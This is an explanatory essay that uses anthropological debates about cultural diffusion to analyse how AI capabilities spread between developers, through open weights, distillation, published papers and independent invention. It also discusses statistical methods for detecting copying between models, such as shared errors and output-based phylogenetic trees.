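# Diffusion and independent invention in AI: how capabilities and safeguards spread between developers, and what this means for open-weight release

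## What anthropologists mean by diffusion and independent invention

Anthropologists use diffusion and independent invention to explain why two societies have the same tool, custom or belief. Diffusion means that it spread from one society to the other through contact, such as trade, migration or teaching. Independent invention means that each society arrived at it without learning it from the other. A third explanation is common origin, in which both societies inherited it from the same earlier source. For example, the French and Spanish words for "hand" (*main* and *mano*) are similar because both languages descend from Latin.

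The same question arises for AI developers, the organisations that train AI models. Suppose one developer releases a model that can find security flaws in software, and a rival releases one with the same ability six months later. The rival may have read the first developer's papers or trained its model on the first model's answers. It may have solved the problem alone. Or both developers may have built on the same earlier research, so the similarity isn't evidence of contact between them. To work out what could have delayed the second model, we need to know which of these happened.

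Anthropologists argued for decades over whether similarities between cultures came from borrowing or from repeated invention. E. B. Tylor, an English scholar who helped found the discipline, called this its "great problem". *Evolution and Diffusion* (White 1957), by the American anthropologist Leslie White, gives two reasons why the question matters. Scholars who explain most similarities by borrowing end up with a different picture of culture from those who explain them by repeated invention. People also want to know what happened in particular cases, such as whether mummification in Peru began there or came from ancient Egypt. White contrasted "independent" origin with "common" origin, which would include a custom that travelled from Egypt to Peru. Separating borrowing from shared inheritance is clearer, because two parties can inherit the same thing without ever meeting.

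### The dispute over diffusion

The leading anthropologists of the nineteenth century were evolutionists. According to Graber, in *The Concise Evolutionary Essays*, Tylor, Herbert Spencer and Lewis Henry Morgan looked for stages of social development, and Morgan's ran from savagery through to civilisation. On this view, likenesses between distant peoples are to be expected, because people with similar minds will find similar solutions to similar problems once they reach the stage at which those problems arise. The word "diffusionist" dates from 1893, according to Wescott (1998), in *Types of Cultural Diffusion*. It was first used as the opposite of "evolutionist", and meant a scholar who traced most folklore to an Old World centre such as Egypt, Mesopotamia or India.

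By the 1920s the argument had become heated. *Culture* (Smith, Malinowski and colleagues, 1927) presents it in four short essays. Grafton Elliot Smith, a professor of anatomy at the University of London, opened with the example of the wooden match. A match looks simple, he wrote, but people made fire in other ways for thousands of years before one man put a chemical mixture on the end of a strip of wood and found that friction would light it. The invention then spread across the world from that one place. A traveller who found a match among people whom no European had visited would conclude at once that they had had some direct or indirect contact with the English invention. Elliot Smith complained that only an ethnologist would suppose the local people had invented it independently.

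He saw no reason to think that people before writing were more inventive than people now, so he held that each ingredient of civilisation had likewise begun in one place, Egypt, and spread from there. His evidence included farming methods that suited the Nile, mummification, the design of early sea-going ships, and the value that nearly every early civilisation set on gold, which he thought a soft and fairly useless metal. He traced their spread through Mesopotamia and India to Cambodia and Java, then across the Pacific to Mexico and Peru.

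Modern archaeologists reject this scheme, and the replies to it have held up better. Herbert Spinden, of Harvard's Peabody Museum, pointed to the calendar. Old World civilisations very often made a year of 365 days by adding five days to twelve months of thirty. The peoples of Central America added five days to eighteen periods of twenty, and they ran this year alongside a separate cycle of 260 days. The length of the solar year explains why the totals match, and a people who had borrowed the calendar would have had little reason to rebuild it on different arithmetic.

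Spinden thought that people had walked into America from Siberia over a land bridge before anyone farmed, already carrying smooth stone tools. People on both sides of the Pacific could then have inherited the design of a polished axe head from shared ancestors, which is an explanation by common origin. Later finds have put the crossing much earlier than he supposed, which weakens this example, but common origin is still a valid kind of explanation.

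Bronislaw Malinowski, who had done fieldwork among Melanesian islanders, disputed the example of the match. He denied that modern inventions start in one place, since different people had separately arrived at the calculus, the steam engine and the telephone, and had then quarrelled over who was first. The Melanesians got their matches from traders and had neither invented them nor learned to make them. When matches ran short during the First World War, Malinowski watched the islanders go back to making fire by rubbing wood, because the chemistry and engineering behind the match had never reached them. Similarly, a business that pays to use an AI model on the developer's servers benefits only while the model is supplied, and may be no closer to being able to make one.

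Malinowski went further and rejected the choice between the two explanations. "Diffusion and invention are always mixed", he wrote. A society that borrows something has to fit it into its own way of life, and partly reinvents it in the process. Inventors, in turn, build on what other people have already done. Malinowski traced the wireless back through Hertz, Maxwell and Faraday to Galileo, with hundreds of forgotten mechanics and mathematicians in between.

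This is a serious objection to sorting cases into two categories, but a weaker one to asking how much passed between two parties and how much the receiver had to supply. Alexander Goldenweiser, of the New School for Social Research, accepted that diffusion and invention are often mixed but still thought some cases were clear. He argued that a Gothic cathedral in Australia could only be the result of diffusion, while a belief as simple and widespread as animism, the idea that things have spirits, must have arisen many times. He also admitted that many cases would stay undecided after the most careful study, which is a warning for anyone who wants to sort AI models this way. Textbooks have since settled near his position. OpenStax's *The Paradoxes of Culture*, for instance, treats diffusion as one of four mechanisms of cultural change that overlap and interact.

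Goldenweiser also complained that almost nobody held the view Elliot Smith was attacking. Tylor had repeatedly disowned the idea that similarities between cultures arise without any contact, and most scholars of the Americas spent their time tracing contacts. Many of those scholars had trained under Franz Boas of Columbia University, who wanted less speculation and more fieldwork. Boas rejected both the evolutionists' sequences of stages and the theory of a single Egyptian source. His 1924 essay "Evolution or Diffusion", reprinted in *Race, Language and Culture* (Boas, 1940), takes its title from the choice between the two views.

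Boas's best evidence for diffusion came from folk tales. Neighbouring peoples in North America shared many more stories than distant peoples did, even where the neighbours spoke unrelated languages. Borrowing would produce that pattern, while repeated invention would not. According to the encyclopedia entry *Diffusion, Cultural*, Boas's school also insisted that borrowing is selective and depends on circumstances. Contact gives a society the opportunity to borrow something, but it must also want the thing and have the means to use it.

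### Borrowing only the idea

In a 1940 paper, Alfred Kroeber, one of Boas's students, described a case that falls between borrowing and invention, which he called stimulus diffusion. A society learns from another that something can be done and adopts the idea without the details. According to Diringer's account of the concept in *Alphabet Key To History Of Mankind*, the new element meets a need that the receiving culture had been unable to fill, and that culture then has to develop its own form.

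The standard example is the Cherokee script. Sequoyah, a Cherokee from what is now Tennessee, could not read English, but he knew that white Americans recorded speech as marks on paper. He began work on a system for his own language in 1809 and arrived at 86 characters, according to the library record for Foreman's *Sequoyah* (1938). Each character stands for a whole syllable, whereas an English letter stands roughly for a single sound. Some of the characters look like Roman letters but have unrelated sounds. For example, the one that resembles a W is read "la", and the one that resembles an H is read "mi". Sequoyah borrowed the idea of writing and some of the shapes, but he worked out how to divide Cherokee into syllables himself.

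Sequoyah took twelve years to get from the idea of writing to a working script, even with finished examples of writing all around him. He completed the syllabary in 1821, and the Cherokee Nation officially adopted it in 1825, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. Adoption took about a third as long as invention, and the obvious difference is that other Cherokee speakers could learn the characters from someone who already knew them, without repeating Sequoyah's work. However, one case proves little about rates in general, and official adoption depends on politics as well as on learning.

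Kroeber's paper also used the example of porcelain, which is less straightforward because Europeans knew much more than that it could be made. They had imported it from China for generations and could handle, break and study it, but German experimenters still had to find their own way to make it in the early eighteenth century. A product can spread long before the method for making it does. Similarly, when an AI developer demonstrates a new ability but keeps the method secret, its rivals learn that the search is worth the money and may be able to test the product, but they still have to find a method themselves.

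Stimulus diffusion therefore fits poorly with a yes-or-no question about copying. The Cherokee syllabary needed Sequoyah's inventive work to exist at all and contact to appear when it did.

### Sahlins and Service on specific and general evolution

Evolutionism came back into favour in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, largely through Leslie White. White's law, as Graber summarises it, was that culture evolves as people harness more energy per head each year, or harness it more efficiently. *Evolution and culture* (1960), a short book edited by Marshall Sahlins and Elman Service, gave the revival much of its vocabulary. Two other anthropologists, Thomas Harding and David Kaplan, contributed to it, and White wrote the foreword.

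Sahlins (1960) draws the central distinction in his chapter "Evolution: Specific and General". He disagreed with the biologist Julian Huxley, who had praised biologists for learning to tell divergence from progress. Sahlins thought that most of them still confused the two, and that anthropologists had done worse. In his terms, specific evolution is the change of particular lines as each adapts to its own surroundings, which produces variety. General evolution is the appearance of forms at a higher overall level than earlier ones, whatever line they belong to. One change can be both. When a people in a dry valley takes up irrigation, it adapts to that valley, and it may also harness more energy and support a larger and more complex society. A loose AI equivalent would be the difference between adjusting a model to read one hospital's X-rays and building a new model that is better at nearly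 everything.

Sahlins also argued that cultural lines can borrow from one another, which matters more for the spread of AI. Once two animal species have separated, a useful trait that appears in one ordinarily stays there, and the other can get it only by evolving it independently (biologists know of exceptions, especially among bacteria). Cultural traits can pass between lines by diffusion, and two traditions can merge. Sahlins concluded that a less developed society, unlike a species, can adopt the achievements of a more developed one wholesale and build on them without going through the stages between.

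Kaplan's contribution to the book, the law of cultural dominance, holds that the system that exploits the energy of an environment more effectively will tend to spread there at the expense of less effective systems. The law covers conquest and displacement as well as borrowing. It indicates which system will tend to spread, but not how fast. Service added a law of evolutionary potential, about why a highly specialised leading system may be badly placed to take the next step.

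Several of the book's ideas predate it. Sahlins named "specific" and "general" evolution, but he credited the underlying idea to Tylor, who had proposed to study culture both "stage by stage" and "along its many lines". In the 1948 edition of his textbook, Kroeber had already contrasted lines that cannot borrow with lines that do, drawing them as two trees, one with branches that only divide and one with branches that grow back together. The opposition between diffusion and independent invention predates Sahlins and Service by at least two generations.

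Sahlins and Service's scheme leaves room for independent invention, since two cultures that face similar conditions may adapt in similar ways. But neither "specific evolution" nor "general evolution" is a name for it, and the book's argument does not depend on it. Sahlins and Service contribute the emphasis on sideways borrowing as a feature of cultural evolution, and the conclusion that latecomers can skip stages. The three-way choice between diffusion, independent invention and common origin comes from the older dispute.

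Later scholars doubted the framework, as did Sahlins himself. *Bye-Bye, Baby! A Cultural Evolutionist's Response to Evolutionary Culture Theorists' Complaints* defends the older tradition against theorists of cultural transmission, who thought that White, Sahlins and Service had offered only "typologies of historical changes". The complaint is partly fair, because classifying changes as specific or general does not explain how a trait gets from one group to another or how long that takes. Sahlins's own doubts were more fundamental. *The Evolution of Marshall Sahlins* explains that by 1976 he was arguing that the line between nature and culture, on which his theory of adaptation had rested, was itself a product of culture. Neither criticism undermines the observation that societies borrow from one another, which is the part of the framework that matters for AI.

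### From societies to AI developers

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights, run them and train them further. Many developers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time, keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the models' answers. But a customer can collect those answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and the model that learns from the answers is called the "student" of the "teacher" that produced them.

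A capability is something a model can do, such as writing software or finding security flaws. A safeguard is anything meant to keep a model from doing harm, such as refusals learned in training, a filter around the model or a company rule. One can spread without the other. Boas's point about selective borrowing applies here, since a developer that wants a rival's capability may not want the rival's safeguards.

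Each route leaves the receiver with a different amount of work. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a finished product and can copy it freely, but does not learn how to make a better one. A developer that distils a rival's model gets examples of its behaviour and has to train a student model on them. A developer that reads a published method avoids much of the search but still has to do all the training. A developer that hears only that something works knows it is worth trying, but has to work out how to do it. An independent inventor has to do the same work without knowing that it can succeed.

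If the anthropologists' distinction is useful for AI, the route by which a capability or safeguard spreads should predict how fast it spreads and what could slow it. The lag between one developer reaching a capability and another reaching it should be shortest when the second has the least work left to do. A developer can hinder distillation by restricting access to its model's answers, and it can withhold its weights, but it cannot recall the weights once others have copies. Secrecy should do little to slow a rival working independently, because that rival's pace depends on its own researchers, money and computers. Two developers who draw on a common origin, such as the same earlier research, may reach a capability at nearly the same time without any contact, and only a change to what they share would delay both.

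These predictions could fail. Lags might be much the same whatever the route, or real cases might mix the routes so thoroughly, as Malinowski would have expected, that nobody can tell which was responsible. Either way, the distinction would still describe how AI spreads, but it would be little help to anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

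## How to tell copying from independent invention

We need to know how a capability spread before we can tell whether the route affected the speed. Developers rarely disclose everything that went into a model, so outsiders usually have to infer the route from how closely two models resemble each other. Anthropologists had the same difficulty with societies that left no written records, and they developed tests for which resemblances point to borrowing.

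### Form and quantity

The best-known tests come from Fritz Graebner, a German ethnologist who published a book on method in 1911. Under his criterion of form, which he credited to the geographer Friedrich Ratzel, a similarity is evidence of contact if neither the object's purpose nor its material requires it. Every bow needs a string and a flexible stave, so two peoples who both have bows may never have been in contact. But Ratzel noticed that certain bows in Africa and Melanesia also shared a particular cross-section and had plaited fittings at the tips. A bow works without plaiting, so this is better evidence of a link, even across an ocean.

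The criterion of quantity is the number of such likenesses. Graebner took it from the literary historian Richard Meyer, and Leo Frobenius, another German ethnologist, had already used it. Frobenius found that West Africa and the islands of Indonesia and Melanesia shared types of shield, house, mask, drum and plant-fibre clothing, as well as the shape of their bows. A whole series of matches is much harder to explain as coincidence than a single match.

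Both criteria carry over to AI models. If two models name Paris as the capital of France, we learn nothing about their history, because every developer trains its models to give correct answers. If both give the same wrong date for an obscure treaty, the match serves no purpose, and several hundred such matches would need an explanation. Teachers who suspect cheating compare wrong answers for the same reason.

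Boas reviewed Graebner's book in 1911 and concluded that it offered no safe way to prove that a similarity came from borrowing rather than independent invention. He noted that two groups are more likely to reach the same solution when a problem has few solutions. Two developers that independently look for the cheapest way to train a model may well settle on the same method. Boas also argued that cultural elements can spread separately, as crops and folk tales often do, so a lack of other similarities does not rule out borrowing. If a developer trained its model only on a rival model's answers to programming questions, the two models' mistakes about history would have little in common.

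Some of Graebner's colleagues made the opposite error of accepting independent invention wherever they could easily imagine it. He replied that being able to imagine how a people might have invented the bow does not show that they did. Likewise, a developer with talented staff and a large budget could have produced a capability alone, but we would still need to find out whether it did.

### Opportunity, and Galton's problem

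Julian Steward, an American anthropologist, thought that scholars were using geography to decide whether a custom had been copied or independently invented. His 1929 critique, reprinted as *Diffusion and Independent Invention* (Steward 1997), blamed the controversy on personal bias and confusion about the principles involved. One of his examples, according to the summary in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1929*, was inverted speech, the custom of saying the opposite of what one means. It occurred in Australia and in three regions of North America. Anthropologists attributed the American cases to diffusion because the regions were close together, and the Australian case to independent invention because Australia was isolated. Steward objected that "by disposing of one factor we beg the question for another". Distance affects how likely contact was, but it cannot show where a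 particular custom came from.

Someone makes the same mistake by assuming that a Chinese developer must have copied an American one, but that two American developers with similar models must have worked separately. Opportunity to copy is even weaker evidence in AI than in anthropology, because most developers can find some way to query a rival's public model. Records of actual contact, such as the query logs behind recent accusations of distillation, are much stronger evidence.

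Counting similarities has another difficulty, known as Galton's problem. In 1888 Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs among about 350 peoples, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent of one another. If ten neighbouring peoples took a custom from the same source, they count as one invention, and treating them as ten exaggerates the evidence. Boas still doubted Tylor's figures for this reason in 1936.

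The problem is severe for AI because many models are modified versions of a few others. Twenty models that give the same wrong answer may all descend from one model that gave it first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a finding that nine frontier models, used as a panel to judge other models' work, provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. Test questions can also overlap. One false belief about chemistry may cause a model to get five questions wrong, and an investigator would overcount by treating these as five separate mistakes.

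### Names and watermarks

Sometimes a model gives a rival's name as its own. Suppose another developer's new model says that it is Claude, made by Anthropic. Its developer had no reason to teach it that, and nobody would come up with the name independently. Graebner held that an element which does not fit its surroundings must have come from elsewhere. Boas rejected this as a general rule because all cultures contain elements that fit badly together, but his objection is weak when the element is a rival's brand name. Unlike most similarities, the name also shows the direction of spread, because it began with Anthropic.

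However, it does not show how Claude's text reached the model. People post chatbot conversations online, and developers train on enormous numbers of web pages, so a model can learn to say that it is Claude even if its developer never sent Claude a question. A single screenshot is even weaker evidence, since the person who took it may have told the model to play a part or picked one odd reply out of hundreds.

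A fair test would ask the model its name many times, in several languages and without other instructions. It would also ask other models trained on web pages from the same period. If those models call themselves Claude just as often, the web pages are enough to explain why this one does.

Watermarks could be better evidence. A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in a model's output, for example by making the model slightly favour words chosen by a secret key. The pattern is arbitrary and does nothing for the reader, so it meets the criterion of form almost perfectly. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up a trace of the pattern, which the teacher's developer can look for with the key. Training on watermarked text from the web could also leave a trace, though probably a fainter one.

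The US government has said that it has evidence of this kind. On July 21, 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese ones. Bessent did not identify the models or the test in that remark. He may have meant hidden patterns, or he may have meant familiar phrases and misplaced names, which are much weaker evidence because the web is full of them. Knowing how often the test wrongly flags models known to be innocent would help readers judge how reliable it is.

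The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Usage records could support or refute this accusation of contact without any comparison of the two models. Even if the accusation is true, other abilities of Moonshot's models may have a different origin. Fedasiuk, for example, regards the company's earlier work on teams of cooperating agents as its own.

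### Trees built from models' outputs

Biologists work out how populations are related by comparing their genes. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted one such method to language models, using only the text the models produce. They gave each model the beginning of a line of text and recorded how it continued. They treated the beginning as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene.

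Yax and colleagues asked models to complete the beginnings of texts from recent collections of mathematics and computer code, to avoid text that the models were likely to have memorised. Every model completes "May the force be with" in the same way, so that phrase cannot help to tell them apart. A beginning with too many plausible continuations does not help either, because even closely related models would seldom complete it the same way. The most informative beginnings allow some variation, much as the criterion of form relies on details that could easily have been different.

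For each pair of models, the method calculates a similarity:

S = Σ(P₁ × P₂) / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the proportions of attempts in which the first and second models gave a particular continuation to a particular beginning. The sums run over all beginnings and continuations. S is 1 when both models give each continuation at the same rate, and 0 when they never give the same continuation to the same beginning. The negative logarithm of S is the distance between the models, and a standard procedure from genetics turns these distances into a tree. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 beginnings with 32 attempts at each, or 4,096 short queries per model. An outsider can therefore run the test cheaply, without access to the weights.

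The study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. One check used five models from the family of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Their developers had disclosed how the five were related, and the method recovered the true pattern of branches when it used mathematics. When it used code instead, it still got the branches right but misplaced the root of the tree. The method also placed most of the larger collection in the correct families.

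The exceptions matter more for detecting copying. The models OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW were mixed together on the tree, although three different organisations had made them. Each had been trained on its developer's own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some of OpenAI's early GPT-3 models were close by, and Yax and colleagues suggested that they might have learned from the same archive. This is a case of common origin, so an investigator who took closeness on the tree as proof of copying would have wrongly accused the developers.

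The tree also does not reliably show which models came first, because the procedure places every model at the tip of a branch, even models such as Mistral 7B that are the parents of others in the sample. Comparisons of commercial chatbots are even less reliable, because the companies' software adds its own text to what the user types, so two models may not be continuing the same passage.

Investigators who have the weights of both models can compare them directly. If one developer started from the other's weights and trained them only a little further, most will usually still be close to their original values. Distillation may not leave this trace, because the student model can start from entirely different weights. In that case, only the student's behaviour can reveal the copying.

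### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. It left out correct answers because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of the questions, however they were developed.

One set of answers came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. On average, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, against about 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The other set came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The average there was 60%, against 33% for random choice. Nearly every pair in both sets matched more often than chance, so this is normal for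 language models and is poor evidence that one copied another.

Closely related models match much more often. Two models in Meta's Llama series, one of which was probably built on the other, picked the same wrong option 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their shared errors. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Independent work is very unlikely to explain so close a match, but the figure doesn't show whether one model was built on the other or both were built on a third. The leaderboard might even have recorded one model's answers under two names.

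Kim and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. The estimates imply about 13.5 extra points if both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, which is high but not exceptional.

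A separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, described by Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure corrects for accuracy and uses the probability that a model gives to each option, as well as its final choice. The similarity makes copying harder to detect among the best models, where people most want to detect it, because these models share many errors anyway. It isn't clear why they do. Good models may converge on the same ways of solving problems, as Boas would have expected where few solutions exist. Their developers may also use more of the same data, or train on the outputs of one another's models.

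Gorbett and colleagues tested how much more similar models' errors are within a family than between families. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether the same statements were true, and read each model's judgement using probes, simple classifiers that work from a model's internal activity. They then calculated the correlation between the models' errors, which is zero when the errors are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them with one type of probe, and 0.42 and 0.35 with another.

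Their formula shows how small a difference this makes. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they will both accept the same false statement at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% on false statements would share 5 errors in every 1,000 statements if their errors were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.26 raises that to about 22, and 0.36 to about 29. An investigator with a few hundred statements would struggle to tell related models from unrelated ones.

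Some of the similarity comes from the questions themselves. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong option would have attracted about 23% of them. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. Some wrong options are tempting, and unrelated models will choose the same ones. A mistake in the official answers would have the same effect, since models that agreed on the right answer would all be marked wrong. Related models among the 37 would also raise the shares, which is Galton's problem again.

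### A worked example

Suppose that two models are both wrong on 20 questions with three wrong options each, and that they pick the same wrong option 12 times. Suppose also that a copy would match its source on 60% of such questions, while independent models would match on 33%, as they would by choosing at random. To compare the two explanations, we divide the probability of this result under copying by its probability under independence. The answer is called the likelihood ratio:

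(0.6 ÷ 0.333)¹² × (0.4 ÷ 0.667)⁸ = 1.8¹² × 0.6⁸ ≈ 19

The evidence favours copying by about 19 to 1. Now suppose that one wrong option on each question is especially plausible, so that independent models match half the time. The ratio becomes 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸, or about 1.5 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. The ratio fell only because we changed our assumption about independent models, since the two models' answers are the same as before.

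The HELM figures weaken the accusation further. In HELM, the average match rate was 60% across all pairs of models, most of which had different developers. If independent models match 60% of the time, 12 matches out of 20 favour neither explanation. The same result is strong evidence against one kind of copying, in which one model is built directly on the other. Such a model might match the original 97% of the time, like the two Llama models, and would almost never differ from it on 8 questions out of 20.

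More questions help only if the assumed rates are right:

| How often independent models match | 12 matches in 20 questions | 120 matches in 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 19 to 1 for copying | over 7 trillion to 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 | about 56 to 1 |
| 60% | even | even |

An investigator who wrongly assumes that independent models choose at random will therefore become more certain of the wrong conclusion as the test gets longer. The calculation also treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. If the 20 questions were ten pairs, with each pair testing a single fact, there would be only six matches out of ten, and the ratio would fall from 19 to about 4.4.

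The probability that copying took place depends on both the likelihood ratio and how plausible copying was beforehand. Someone who started with odds of 10 to 1 against copying would put the probability at about 66% after a ratio of 19, and at about 13% after a ratio of 1.5.

Instead of assuming how often independent models would match the alleged source, an investigator could measure it by testing models of similar accuracy and date, known to have no connection with the source, on the same questions. If the suspect model matches the source far more often than any of them do, tempting options and ordinary web data are unlikely to be the reason, because those would have affected the other models too. The investigator could also test an earlier version of the suspect model. If its developer began copying between the two versions, the newer one should have moved closer to the alleged source than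 to other models of the same quality. Even if both comparisons suggest copying, the two developers might have bought the same private dataset. Ruling that out would take training records or logs of who had access to what.

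## Published methods, known results and independent work

Comparing two models' answers can show that one learned from the other. But a developer can also learn from a rival's research paper, from someone who used to work there, or just from the news that something worked. If it then trains its own model from scratch, the model's answers may show no sign of that influence. The best evidence about these routes comes from cases where we know roughly what the second developer knew at the start, and can ask what it still had to find out and pay for.

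### Papers and code

A follower learns the most from a paper published with its code. It then knows that the method works, which settings to use and how to implement it. It still needs data, computing power (compute) and engineers who can keep a large training run from failing. If the paper comes without code, the engineers have to write it. If the settings are missing too, they have to find them by trial and error, which uses more compute.

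In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, then the world's largest language model. The paper gave the design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he finished in 2022 after consulting about 30 experts.

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but kept it private for another year. Outsiders could not obtain an equal model until 23 months after the paper, when Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied for them. Meta had built OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3. It scored about 2% worse on average over 14 tests, close enough for Cottier to count it as equal.

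Cottier concluded that a lack of compute had held followers back most, and then a lack of expertise in training models of that size. He estimated the total compute cost, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, at $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Publication explains only part of the difference, because Meta also saved a great deal by starting later and using a newer chip that could be up to six times as efficient.

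Money and skill could partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the staff and hardware to reproduce GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

He also estimated what particular pieces of information were worth. Several of the estimates concern EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers that tried to reproduce GPT-3 and reached a model about a ninth of its size.

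| Information | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All the settings for a training run | Cuts the compute cost of a replication by 8% | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's settings, which EleutherAI reused | Saved one month | Zero to three months |
| Lack of open training code | Delayed EleutherAI by two months | One to six months |
| Lack of open training code | Delayed Meta by two weeks | One to six weeks |
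| Lack of large datasets and code to prepare them | Delayed EleutherAI by four weeks | One to ten weeks |

These figures are mostly Cottier's judgement, as the wide ranges suggest, but even the upper ends are small compared with a wait of 23 months. A new idea could be worth much more. In 2022 DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and Cottier estimated that the rule would cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds.

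How useful a paper is also depends on what its readers already have. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. In Cottier's view, they had lacked only knowledge of how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably models improved with size. EleutherAI needed the settings, the code and a sponsor to provide its compute.

### Staff who change employer

People who move from one developer to another bring knowledge that papers usually omit, such as which experiments failed and how to fix a training run that has gone wrong. The new employer still has to buy the compute, collect the data and train the model, but it may avoid months of trial and error.

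Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists job moves and gossip among researchers as two ways methods spread. But researchers move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while others go from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have a lot. The leading companies also pay more. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Job moves may therefore bring as much knowledge to the leading companies as they take away.

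The effect of one person's move is hard to isolate. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, went from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper. He told Cottier that the Gopher team began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then increased support for the work inside the company. Gopher's seven-month lag behind GPT-3 therefore reflects work already under way, the news of GPT-3, and perhaps what Irving knew.

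### The news that something works

Epoch AI describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer announces a breakthrough and others, realising they can do it too, put money and people into catching up.

The name comes from athletics. In May 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. The popular story is that runners had been held back by the belief that it was impossible, but Landy had been running the mile in about four minutes and two seconds since 1952 and might well have run it in under four that summer anyway. Likewise, an AI developer that succeeds soon after a rival's announcement may already have been close.

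A well-documented case from biology began in late 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind had explained its design only in outline, and a small university team set out to match it. The team's paper, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, describes trying many ways of passing information between the parts of a network "in the absence of a published method". The first successful design had one track for the protein's sequence and another for the distances between its parts. The team then added a third track for positions in three-dimensional space.

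RoseTTAFold came out on July 15, 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full description of AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI counts it as a near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2 within seven months. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold may have used only half as much compute.

The university team was unusually well placed to catch up because its earlier system had been the next best after AlphaFold 2 in the contest. The team knew AlphaFold 2's score, and DeepMind had also revealed that the network went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a structure. DeepMind had named some of the main components, but not the exact design or how it trained the network. A less expert group would probably have learned much less from the same information.

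### Reasoning models after o1

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before it answers. OpenAI announced the first, o1, on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

OpenAI also disclosed its general approach, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. But the announcement did not give the rule for awarding rewards, the training data or the model's size. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

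Outside groups soon began to guess at the undisclosed details of o1. *O1 Replication Journey*, a progress report from October 2024, criticised the lack of transparency. It did not aim to match o1, because information and resources were too limited. It proposed "journey learning", which trains a model on whole attempts at a problem, including the mistakes and corrections.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, presented a reasoning model that solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 in their comparison. They also described what they had tried, including the failures, which a rival could normally learn about only by hiring someone who had worked on the project.

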